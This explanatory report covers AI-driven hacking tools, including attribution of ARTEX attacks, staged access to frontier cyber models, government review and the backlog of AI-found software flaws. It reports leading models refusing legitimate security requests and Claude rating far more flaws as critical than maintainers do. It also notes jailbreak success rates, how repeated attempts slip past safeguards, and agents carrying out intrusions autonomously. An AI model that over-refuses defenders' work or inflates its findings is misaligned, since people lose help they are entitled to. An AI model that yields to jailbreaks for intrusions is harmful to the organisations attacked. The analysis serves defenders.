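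By late November Microsoft had also seen two North Korean groups and a criminal group based in Cambodia using it.

A publicly available tool is a poor clue to who carried out an attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain group was responsible, and then discover that the attacker used ARTEX. If the group uses ARTEX in half of its attacks and other attackers use it in 1% of theirs, the chance rises to about 93%. If other attackers use it in 25% of theirs, the chance rises only to about 33%. Someone who wanted to frame a Chinese group could also download ARTEX, connect a Chinese model and write the instructions in Chinese.

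This matters for the most prominent breach in which officials suspect ARTEX was used. In late November the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The reports, summarised in WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), rely mostly on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the breach said early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. The investigators may have better evidence that they haven't disclosed, but the use of ARTEX alone is weak evidence of China's involvement. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) reports that the attackers' identity and precise method remain unclear.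 Press reports also link ARTEX to break-ins at the European Commission and the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command.

Working hours and programming style also reveal less about the person in charge when AI agents are involved, because agents can work through the night and the model writes many of the scripts. But agents keep detailed records, which investigators can sometimes obtain. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's operator gave instructions in Chinese, and Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations. Careless attackers are more likely to expose such records, so the attackers the public learns most about may not be typical.

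### Who profits from a threat report?

Nearly everyone who publishes evidence on these attacks has a commercial interest in the subject. Forrester calls AI developers' threat reports marketing, because they are meant to reassure business customers that the developer detects and stops abuse. An AI company may also benefit if people believe its model is powerful enough to interest foreign spies.

Security companies have similar incentives. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's protection software. That detail is useful to defenders, but it also promotes CrowdStrike's product. Microsoft stressed that the ConnectWise attack didn't result from a flaw in Microsoft's systems. Google, which owns Mandiant, predicted in November that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would arrive within three to six months (Infosecurity Magazine's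 *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*).

The reports may still be accurate, but they deserve more trust when outsiders can check them. CrowdStrike published indicators from the Vapor Panda campaign and a list of traces that ARTEX leaves on a machine (National Law Review, *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 2026). Companies can search for these themselves, and CrowdStrike's account becomes more credible if many of them find the traces where it predicted. But this wouldn't confirm that the attackers were Chinese, because another group could leave the same ARTEX traces.

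Separate evidence from a second company also helps. The security firm Huntress detected the ConnectWise attack before Microsoft announced who was behind it, and confirmed break-ins at 162 organisations. These findings are good evidence that the attack was real and large. They also correct the impression from some news reports that the attackers broke into 2,250 customer environments. That widely quoted figure counts the environments they tried to enter. There was less independent support for the attribution, since ConnectWise's statement relied partly on Microsoft's own intelligence.

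### Which decisions depend on the answer

Attribution has to be more reliable when a mistake would do more harm. If a company patches a server because it wrongly suspects Chinese spies, the patch still protects the server. But a government that sanctions the wrong firm punishes innocent people and shows the attacker that it was fooled.

| Decision | What the decision-maker has to know |
|---|---|
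| Patch, restrict access, detect intrusions | How the attack works |
| Ban accounts from an AI service | Which accounts the same operator controls |
| Predict the next targets | The operator's motive and past behaviour |
| Make an arrest | Who the operator is, with evidence fit for a court |
| Impose sanctions or protest to a government | Who sponsors or assists the operator |

CISA's advice is a good example of defence that doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. The agency said the new tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, only the speed and scale. It recommended taking systems off the internet where possible, patching, stronger log-ins and dividing up networks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that several other countries' agencies had given much the same advice in the previous month. Ireland's agency also suggested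 decoys, because the tools work too fast to avoid them.

Defenders can also detect an attack without knowing who is behind it. Attackers using ARTEX can easily change their internet addresses, but it is harder for them to hide bursts of requests, rapid retries and jumps from one stage of an attack to the next. Britain's NCSC expects future tools to be stealthier, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Attribution would usually come too late to help with detection. Microsoft named Storm-0940 only six days after the first reports of the ConnectWise attack, but in another ARTEX case an agent went from searching public code for passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

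Evaluation findings can guide defenders without attribution too, as UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's models did.

An AI company can ban a user without knowing their name or nationality, though Anthropic tries to work out who is behind an account "where the evidence allows". It is still useful to link accounts run by the same operator, because otherwise someone who is banned can carry on with another account. Moderate confidence in a link is often enough for a ban, because the company can restore access if the link turns out to be wrong.

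Attribution is more useful for predicting what attackers will do next. In the South Korean case, the thief had asked Claude to find groups that trade in stolen data, and the financial regulator warned the banks' customers about phishing and loan scams. Customers of a company robbed by spies would have less reason to expect a scam. But a group's history is an unreliable guide. CrowdStrike says that before October, Vapor Panda had mainly attacked governments, think tanks, and energy and mining organisations. The targets in October included drug companies, which would have thought themselves safe if they had relied on this record.

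Sanctions and diplomacy can't begin without attribution. Freedom Bunker recounts that after Chinese state hackers broke into the US Treasury in 2024, the department sanctioned a hacker it connected to the breach. China regularly denies such accusations, so the accuser needs evidence that will persuade other countries, and may have to reveal how it obtained some of that evidence. Ruling out a state can matter just as much. When a series of computer outages alarmed Americans in November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said on television that the outages were not state-sponsored, which removed one reason to retaliate.

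The needs of defenders and investigators can also conflict. A company under attack wants to shut the intruder out at once, but if it wipes the machines, it may destroy the evidence of who the intruder was. The FBI's advisory asked victims to save their logs and other technical evidence before revoking stolen access, but not to delay urgent containment. If an attack takes five minutes, a company can save the evidence and contain the attack only if it already keeps copies of its logs somewhere the intruder can't reach.

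## How early should defenders be told?

The FBI published its warning about ARTEX at least ten weeks after attackers began using the tool. By then the FBI could describe real break-ins and list indicators. A warning in August would have contained much less, but companies could have used the extra weeks to take exposed systems off the internet. Anyone who holds an evaluation finding faces a similar choice between warning early and waiting for more detail, usually before the first attack.

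An early warning gives defenders more time to act than a later one, but it is more likely to be wrong and may leak before there is a fix. The best time to warn them depends largely on what the sender wants people to do.

Suppose that after a week, the testers in the invented GateLink case are 60% sure the flaw exists in the real product, and would need three more weeks to be certain. Switching off remote login for those three weeks would cost a water utility $2,000 in extra site visits, and a break-in would cost it $200,000. If the testers were certain of the flaw, switching off remote login would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in during those weeks was above 1%. At 60%, the chance of a break-in if the flaw is real would have to be above about 1.7%, which is only slightly higher. Uncertainty therefore matters little when the advice is cheap to follow and easy to reverse, but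 it matters far more when the advice is to replace GateLink altogether. False alarms also do harm that this calculation leaves out, because a utility that has switched off remote login twice for nothing may ignore the third warning.

### Deadlines and patches

The established compromise for individual software flaws is coordinated disclosure with a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker issues a fix in time, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. The deadline exists because some makers would otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years.

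In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. Companies that build the product into their own products can then prepare for a patch. The announcement leaves out the technical details, so attackers learn that a flaw has been found but not what it is.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the change was meant to prevent. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. With open-source software, they may not have to wait for the new version, because maintainers often make the fix in a public code repository first. Slow installation can cause serious harm. The Apache Software Foundation fixed a flaw in its Struts software in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to break into the credit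 bureau Equifax, which hadn't installed the fix, and took data on about 147 million people.

AI models make this kind of attack easier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra took control far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used many fewer tokens. These are OpenAI's own results, from a version with fewer restrictions than most customers get, but they suggest that defenders can no longer count on weeks between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes.

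During the same test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI announced this without saying where the flaws were, while it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers.

A 90-day deadline works less well for a general capability. If a model gets better at breaking into company networks, no single software maker can fix the problem in that time, and the model's developer has to decide whom to tell first.

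### Who got Mythos Preview first?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company held it back to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of these partners make software or protect other people's. Choosing them is sensible because one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects millions of customers who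 never see the model. But it leaves out organisations that run unusual or home-made systems, which nobody else will check for them.

It is harder to establish when governments and banks were first briefed. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named partners, had access from the start. UK AISI published its test of the model the same month, including the first complete run through its mock company network, so anyone could read an independent assessment within weeks. Yet *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in early June financial regulators were still looking for more information about the newest models.

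According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company admitted about 150 more organisations to the project on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. These organisations joined 56 days after the first group. If attackers got a comparable model five months after the April announcement, that delay would have used up more than a third of the newcomers' head start.

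The argument for a small first group is that access can leak. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Particle News, an aggregator, reported that Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access to Mythos when the programme had only 40 to 50 partners.

The restriction couldn't stop Anthropic's competitors from developing similar capabilities. UK AISI took the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one company, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI was preparing to give a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026). Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI also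 controlled who could use its model for hacking. But any plan that relied on Anthropic alone to keep the capability scarce would have failed within a month.

### The 30-day review

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which also created the classified tests of hacking ability. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to protect critical infrastructure. The order says none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

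*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says a draft from May allowed the government 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, says the public normally gets a model only after the trusted partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

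Such a queue divides the head start unequally. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and attackers can download an equally capable one on 1 August. The government gets the developer's model at once and has five months to prepare. Trusted partners get it on 31 March, after a 30-day government review, and have four months. If everyone else waits another 30 days, they have three. A 90-day review would leave the partners two months. The review helps people outside the government only if officials share what they learn before it ends, or if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards.

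The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August but didn't publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, log who used it, and limit their own employees' access.

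Officials also asked companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. Tests of a nearly finished model are more reliable, because an early version may be weaker or behave differently. But if the review finds something alarming, little time remains to act before the planned release. Limiting the staff's access could make this worse if it keeps out the engineers who would have to fix the problem. A short test of an early version, followed by a full review near release, would give defenders an early warning and then a more reliable result.

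Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on 13 October. But the government had already been involved in several releases.

| Model | Government's part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June | The public lost access; Anthropic strengthened security before the models returned |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch on 26 June | General release on 9 July, after government approval |
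| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Got the model before its release in July | Google announced that it had given the government early access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Got the model for review before release | Staged release from 3 September |

Only Astra's release came after the framework was ready, so the table mostly shows how the government acted while it was still writing the rules. Public accounts of these reviews cover who got the models and when, but don't describe any resulting warnings to hospitals or utilities.

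*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls made the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". The timing supports this view, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have refused without the threat of export controls. The Center concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

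### Complaints from those left out

Even the companies at the August meeting had trouble following the framework. Officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final document, so they worked largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One person described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The companies also still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

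Companies that weren't invited knew less. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Developers of open-weight models, which the framework leaves out, weren't sure whether they could submit a model. Leaving them out is odd from a defender's point of view, because review before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall afterwards. The government could have invited American developers of open-weight models, even though it can't make Chinese companies take part.

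Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. An attacker wouldn't learn how to break into anything from the framework's rules on timing and eligibility, so the case for publishing at least those rules is strong.

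American allies also had to guess how the process would work. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that American officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, and that one official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. UK AISI did test Astra before its release. But British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so every week that British testers wait shortens those hospitals' head start too.

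### Astra in stages

OpenAI warned the public about Astra unusually early. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level on its own risk scale. At this level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's experts had reached their conclusion the night before, from tests only a few days old. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating.

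The August warning made its uncertainty clear and turned out to be right. It gave the public almost four weeks' notice before the release, but it didn't identify any product to fix. In practice, it was mainly useful as a signal for security teams to speed up work they had already planned.

OpenAI then released Astra in stages. A small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities first. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the others. According to SiliconANGLE, Astra went to a limited number of customers on 3 September, with ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface to follow within days. Approved defenders were to get the advanced abilities later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. From October, OpenAI offered this access at half price to every verified federal,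 state, local and tribal government body in the United States. A town that runs its own waterworks could therefore qualify within about a month of the launch, much sooner than most small operators could have hoped for from Glasswing.

Anthropic had withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, while OpenAI released Astra widely and restricted what people could do with it. This lets everyone use Astra for ordinary work, but it depends on the safeguards working. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get through at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some requests with separate classifiers, but a patient attacker may still get through despite the high refusal rate.

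Strict safeguards also get in defenders' way. Many security professionals had complained that the leading models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more of these refusals at launch than it ultimately wanted. Defenders who qualify for Daybreak Blue can avoid some of them, but those still waiting for approval may get less help from Astra during the weeks when it would be most useful.

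### How long is the head start?

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI measured the gap by finding an older closed model with similar results. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the mock company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

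A five-month lag before attackers get a capability could leave defenders no spare time. Suppose developers and testers need one month to validate a finding, the software's maker needs one month to write a fix, and users need three months to install it. These steps take five months in total, so the last users install the fix just as attackers get the capability. The durations are assumptions, and the real ones vary widely between products.

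| Plan | Total time | Margin with a 4-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 months | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Validation takes half as long | 4.5 months | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| The fix takes half as long | 4.5 months | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Installation takes half as long | 3.5 months | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

Saving a day helps equally at any step, but installation has the most days to save. Suppose 900 GateLink devices need the patch and their owners install it at a steady rate. With a four-month lag, 300 devices are still unpatched when attackers catch up. Halving the time spent on validation or on the fix would leave 150 unpatched, and halving installation time would leave none.

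Installation matters even more once attackers can learn from the patch. If they need only a week to work out the flaw, about 830 of the 900 devices are still unpatched when they finish. For those devices, it no longer matters much how far open-weight models lag behind or how much time the maker saved earlier. Halving the installation time still helps, because it cuts the average time a device stays unpatched after the maker publishes the fix from six and a half weeks to just over three.

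Defenders can also save time by starting work before the patch is ready. If the utilities need the first of their three months to find out where they use GateLink, they could do that while the maker writes the patch and shorten the whole process from five months to four. To start early, they would need only the product's name and advice to prepare. The maker could keep the details of the flaw to itself until the patch was ready.

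The usual disclosure deadlines also leave little time to spare. Project Zero's 90 days for a fix and 30 days for installation add up to about four months, the low end of UK AISI's range. A maker that uses the full 90 days for every flaw may therefore give its customers too little time, even though it is following the normal rules.

### Why the lag is only a rough guide

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is less precise than it looks. On the mock network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was released. So the lag on that test was more than seven months. UK AISI treats the mock networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to a real attack than short tasks are.

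The estimate also compares open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Adding 4 to 7 months to the announcement of Mythos Preview would suggest that open-weight models will match it between early August and early November, but UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether they will repeat those jumps. A later test was somewhat reassuring. The Decoder reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks from known flaws. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block such work, so an attacker could use its full ability.

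Attackers may also get more out of an open-weight model than UK AISI did, since the testers made no special effort to optimise the ones they tried. Price matters too, since a full-length run on the mock network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help a great deal if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if there is a step it can never complete.

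Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. They can jailbreak a closed one, steal a customer's access key, or work for a government that has its own unreleased models. Others will take longer than the lag, because they need time to build tools around a new model and learn to use it.

Models well behind the frontier may also be able to exploit a particular flaw. In the GateLink case, an open-weight model that was already public got past the login page in 1 of 40 runs. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who ran it 100 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Because attackers could already use this model, the utilities' head start would have ended before the developer finished its test.

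## Can software flaws be fixed as fast as AI models find them?

Companies that repair their own products are coping much better than the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. But by 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

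### From a finding to an installed patch

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used in billions of devices. The model built a working attack that would let someone forge the certificates that identify websites, so a visitor to a fake bank website would have seen nothing wrong. The flaw had a fix by late May, but a flaw like this has to go through seven steps before users are safe.

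| Step | Who does it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A security firm or the maintainer | Someone has to reproduce the flaw |
| Removing duplicates | The finder, the firm or the maintainer | Two reports can describe the same bug differently |
| Severity ranking | The AI model, then the firm, then the maintainer | Their ratings often disagree |
| Notice | The firm or the finder | Busy maintainers ask for fewer reports |
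| Fix | The maintainer | Many maintainers are unpaid |
| Release | The maintainer | Some projects save up fixes for the next version |
| Installation | Users, and companies that build the software into products | They have to find every copy |

Anthropic has engaged six outside firms to validate flaws and write reports for maintainers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the company includes a suggested fix where it can and tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending a large batch of reports. If the maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It keeps to the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, but generally waits 45 days after a fix, rather than Project Zero's 30, before publishing the full technical details.

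In May Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. That average can only include flaws that had been fixed, and by then maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Most of the others had probably already waited more than two weeks or would end up doing so. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

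Waiting for the next release to publish a fix is also riskier than it used to be. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up. They had seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently, which an attacker could also do.

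A recent OpenSSH flaw shows why installing fixes is hard. It mainly affected Alpine, a small version of Linux that programmers often build into containers (ready-made packages of software), so a company may be running copies it doesn't know about. Attackers were already using the flaw on 9 November, when CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

### What the counts include

Anthropic's dashboard gives the most detailed public count of flaws found by AI models. It covers open-source software only.

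| Anthropic's count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Candidates that a firm has examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review, and 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly and that may include false alarms |
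| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws with a published fix, whether or not users have installed it |

Work piles up both before and after candidates reach maintainers. About 28,000 candidates had neither gone through a firm's review nor gone directly to a maintainer. Another 4,458 had reached maintainers but had no known fix.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share with a fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled. On average, the totals grew by about 149 reports and 23 fixes a week.

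Critics cite a lower figure, from the ledger of individual findings that Anthropic also publishes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 of these findings as fixed. VulnCheck says fixes have stalled, citing only 15 fixes added to the ledger since September. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Garrity had already complained in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), that the two sources didn't match. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in questioning a competitor's numbers, but the mismatch is real and Anthropic should explain it.

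Outsiders can check some of the ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code calculated from the details. Changing the details would change the code, so when Anthropic releases the details, readers can confirm that they match the hash. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it published the hash.

### How many of the flaws are real, and how many are serious?

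The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but the share can be much lower for reports that reach maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 19 of the 34 he had checked by 6 November weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were real but of low severity.

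These results don't necessarily conflict. The firms' rate counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainer won't fix, and it excludes reports that no firm reviewed. Curl is also a single, heavily examined project. But the comparison suggests that the 94.2% rate is a poor guide to how many of the reports a maintainer receives will be useful.

Anthropic said in its March policy that a human researcher had generally confirmed every finding it reported. By November, it had sent 63% of its reports directly to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic says maintainers had asked for some of these unreviewed reports, and a maintainer with good tools may prefer to get them early. It also offers a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Both practices move the checking from paid firms to maintainers, who are often unpaid.

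Many of the direct reports also turned out to be duplicates. In October Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 direct reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November figure is lower because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Of the 7,349 entries in the ledger, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn.

Severity ratings are another source of wasted effort. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers' ratings probably deserve more weight because they know how people use their software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty part. However, they may be tempted to play down flaws in their own work.

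### Other counts

Anthropic's roughly 50 original Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these results, since companies usually keep unfixed flaws secret. The total also doesn't show how many flaws the partners had repaired.

Google's figures are harder to compare. Its Big Sleep agent found the roughly 20 flaws in summer 2025. That October, Google DeepMind said that CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. Both figures predate the latest models. In early November 2026, one release of Google's Chrome browser fixed more than 200 bugs, but the total doesn't separate bugs found by AI models from the rest.

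Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by its November update, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools with much of the rise. This total, too, includes fixes for flaws found by any source, so it shows that a large company can publish many more patches, but not whether it is keeping up with the flaws AI finds.

Open-source maintainers have less room to expand. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, assigns entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation still published 34 entries that September, its highest monthly total so far. No emergency came during the break, so other projects may be able to pause too, but reports kept arriving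 at close to the usual rate.

Companies can assign paid staff to repair code they control, which helps explain why they patch flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used the tool with another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers have to read a stranger's report, check whether it is correct and coordinate a public release, often after a day at another job.

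### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose maintainers receive 500 confirmed flaws a week and can fix 300. The queue grows by 200 a week, so 2,400 flaws are waiting after twelve weeks. If the maintainers work in order of arrival, the next flaw waits about eight weeks for a fix.

Now suppose that attackers could easily use 25 of each week's 500 flaws, which adds up to 300 dangerous flaws over twelve weeks. The maintainers fix 3,600 flaws in that time whichever ones they choose, but their choice greatly affects how many dangerous ones remain.

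| How maintainers choose | All flaws waiting | Dangerous flaws waiting |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,400 | 120 |
| From the 91.5% that a model rates as serious | 2,400 | About 103 |
| From a list of the 100 most exploitable each week, then at random | 2,400 | 30 |

If the maintainers choose flaws at random, they leave 40% of the dangerous ones unfixed, the same share as for all flaws. Concentrating on the 91.5% that the model rates as serious hardly helps, even if they include every dangerous flaw, because there are about 458 of them a week and the maintainers can fix only 300. The shorter list works much better. In the example it catches 20 of the 25 dangerous flaws each week, and the maintainers fix about half of the other five while working through the flaws that aren't on it.

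Removing duplicates, by contrast, would shorten the queue. Duplicates make up 22.5% of the entries in Anthropic's ledger. If the same share of the 500 flaws found each week were duplicates, and each took as long to handle as a new flaw, removing them in advance would leave about 388 a week. The queue would then reach 1,050 after twelve weeks instead of 2,400.

Figures from 2026 suggest that the share of flaws attackers use can be very small. Of the roughly 95,000 CVE entries assigned that year by mid-November, only about 200 were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic and has found evidence that attackers used two of them. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November and knew of attacks on just one, in its email program Outlook.

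CISA's catalogue is a sensible place for a busy administrator to start. *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026) reports, for example, that the agency added two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote access product, in early November. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack, and nobody has to report every attack. The catalogue can't show which unlisted flaws attackers will use next.

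To estimate that, maintainers need to know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code from the internet, how much access a successful attack would give, and whether a working attack exists. AI models can help determine whether a working attack exists, as Mythos Preview did with wolfSSL. A company also has to consider where it runs the software, because a moderate flaw in the program that controls a hospital's drug pumps may matter more than a critical one on an isolated test machine.

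Ranking flaws reduces the danger from those still waiting to be fixed but doesn't remove it. Attackers can combine two minor flaws into a serious attack, and a flaw that looked impractical to exploit may be easy for a better model months later. If new flaws keep arriving faster than maintainers can fix them, the low-ranked ones will never be fixed, so maintainers would have to recheck them from time to time.

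### Gold Eagle

The US government opened Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July 2026. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. Executive Order 14409 also required the Treasury to consult the national cyber director and the NSA.

AI developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* says the participants include developers of open-source AI models.

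The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software. If two banks and a power company all plan to scan the same encryption library, for instance, they could agree that one will do it while the others scan something else. The clearinghouse is also supposed to discover and validate flaws, decide which fixes should come first, and help distribute them. Gold reports that a White House official told CNN that a team of government and industry engineers would also help fix the flaws.

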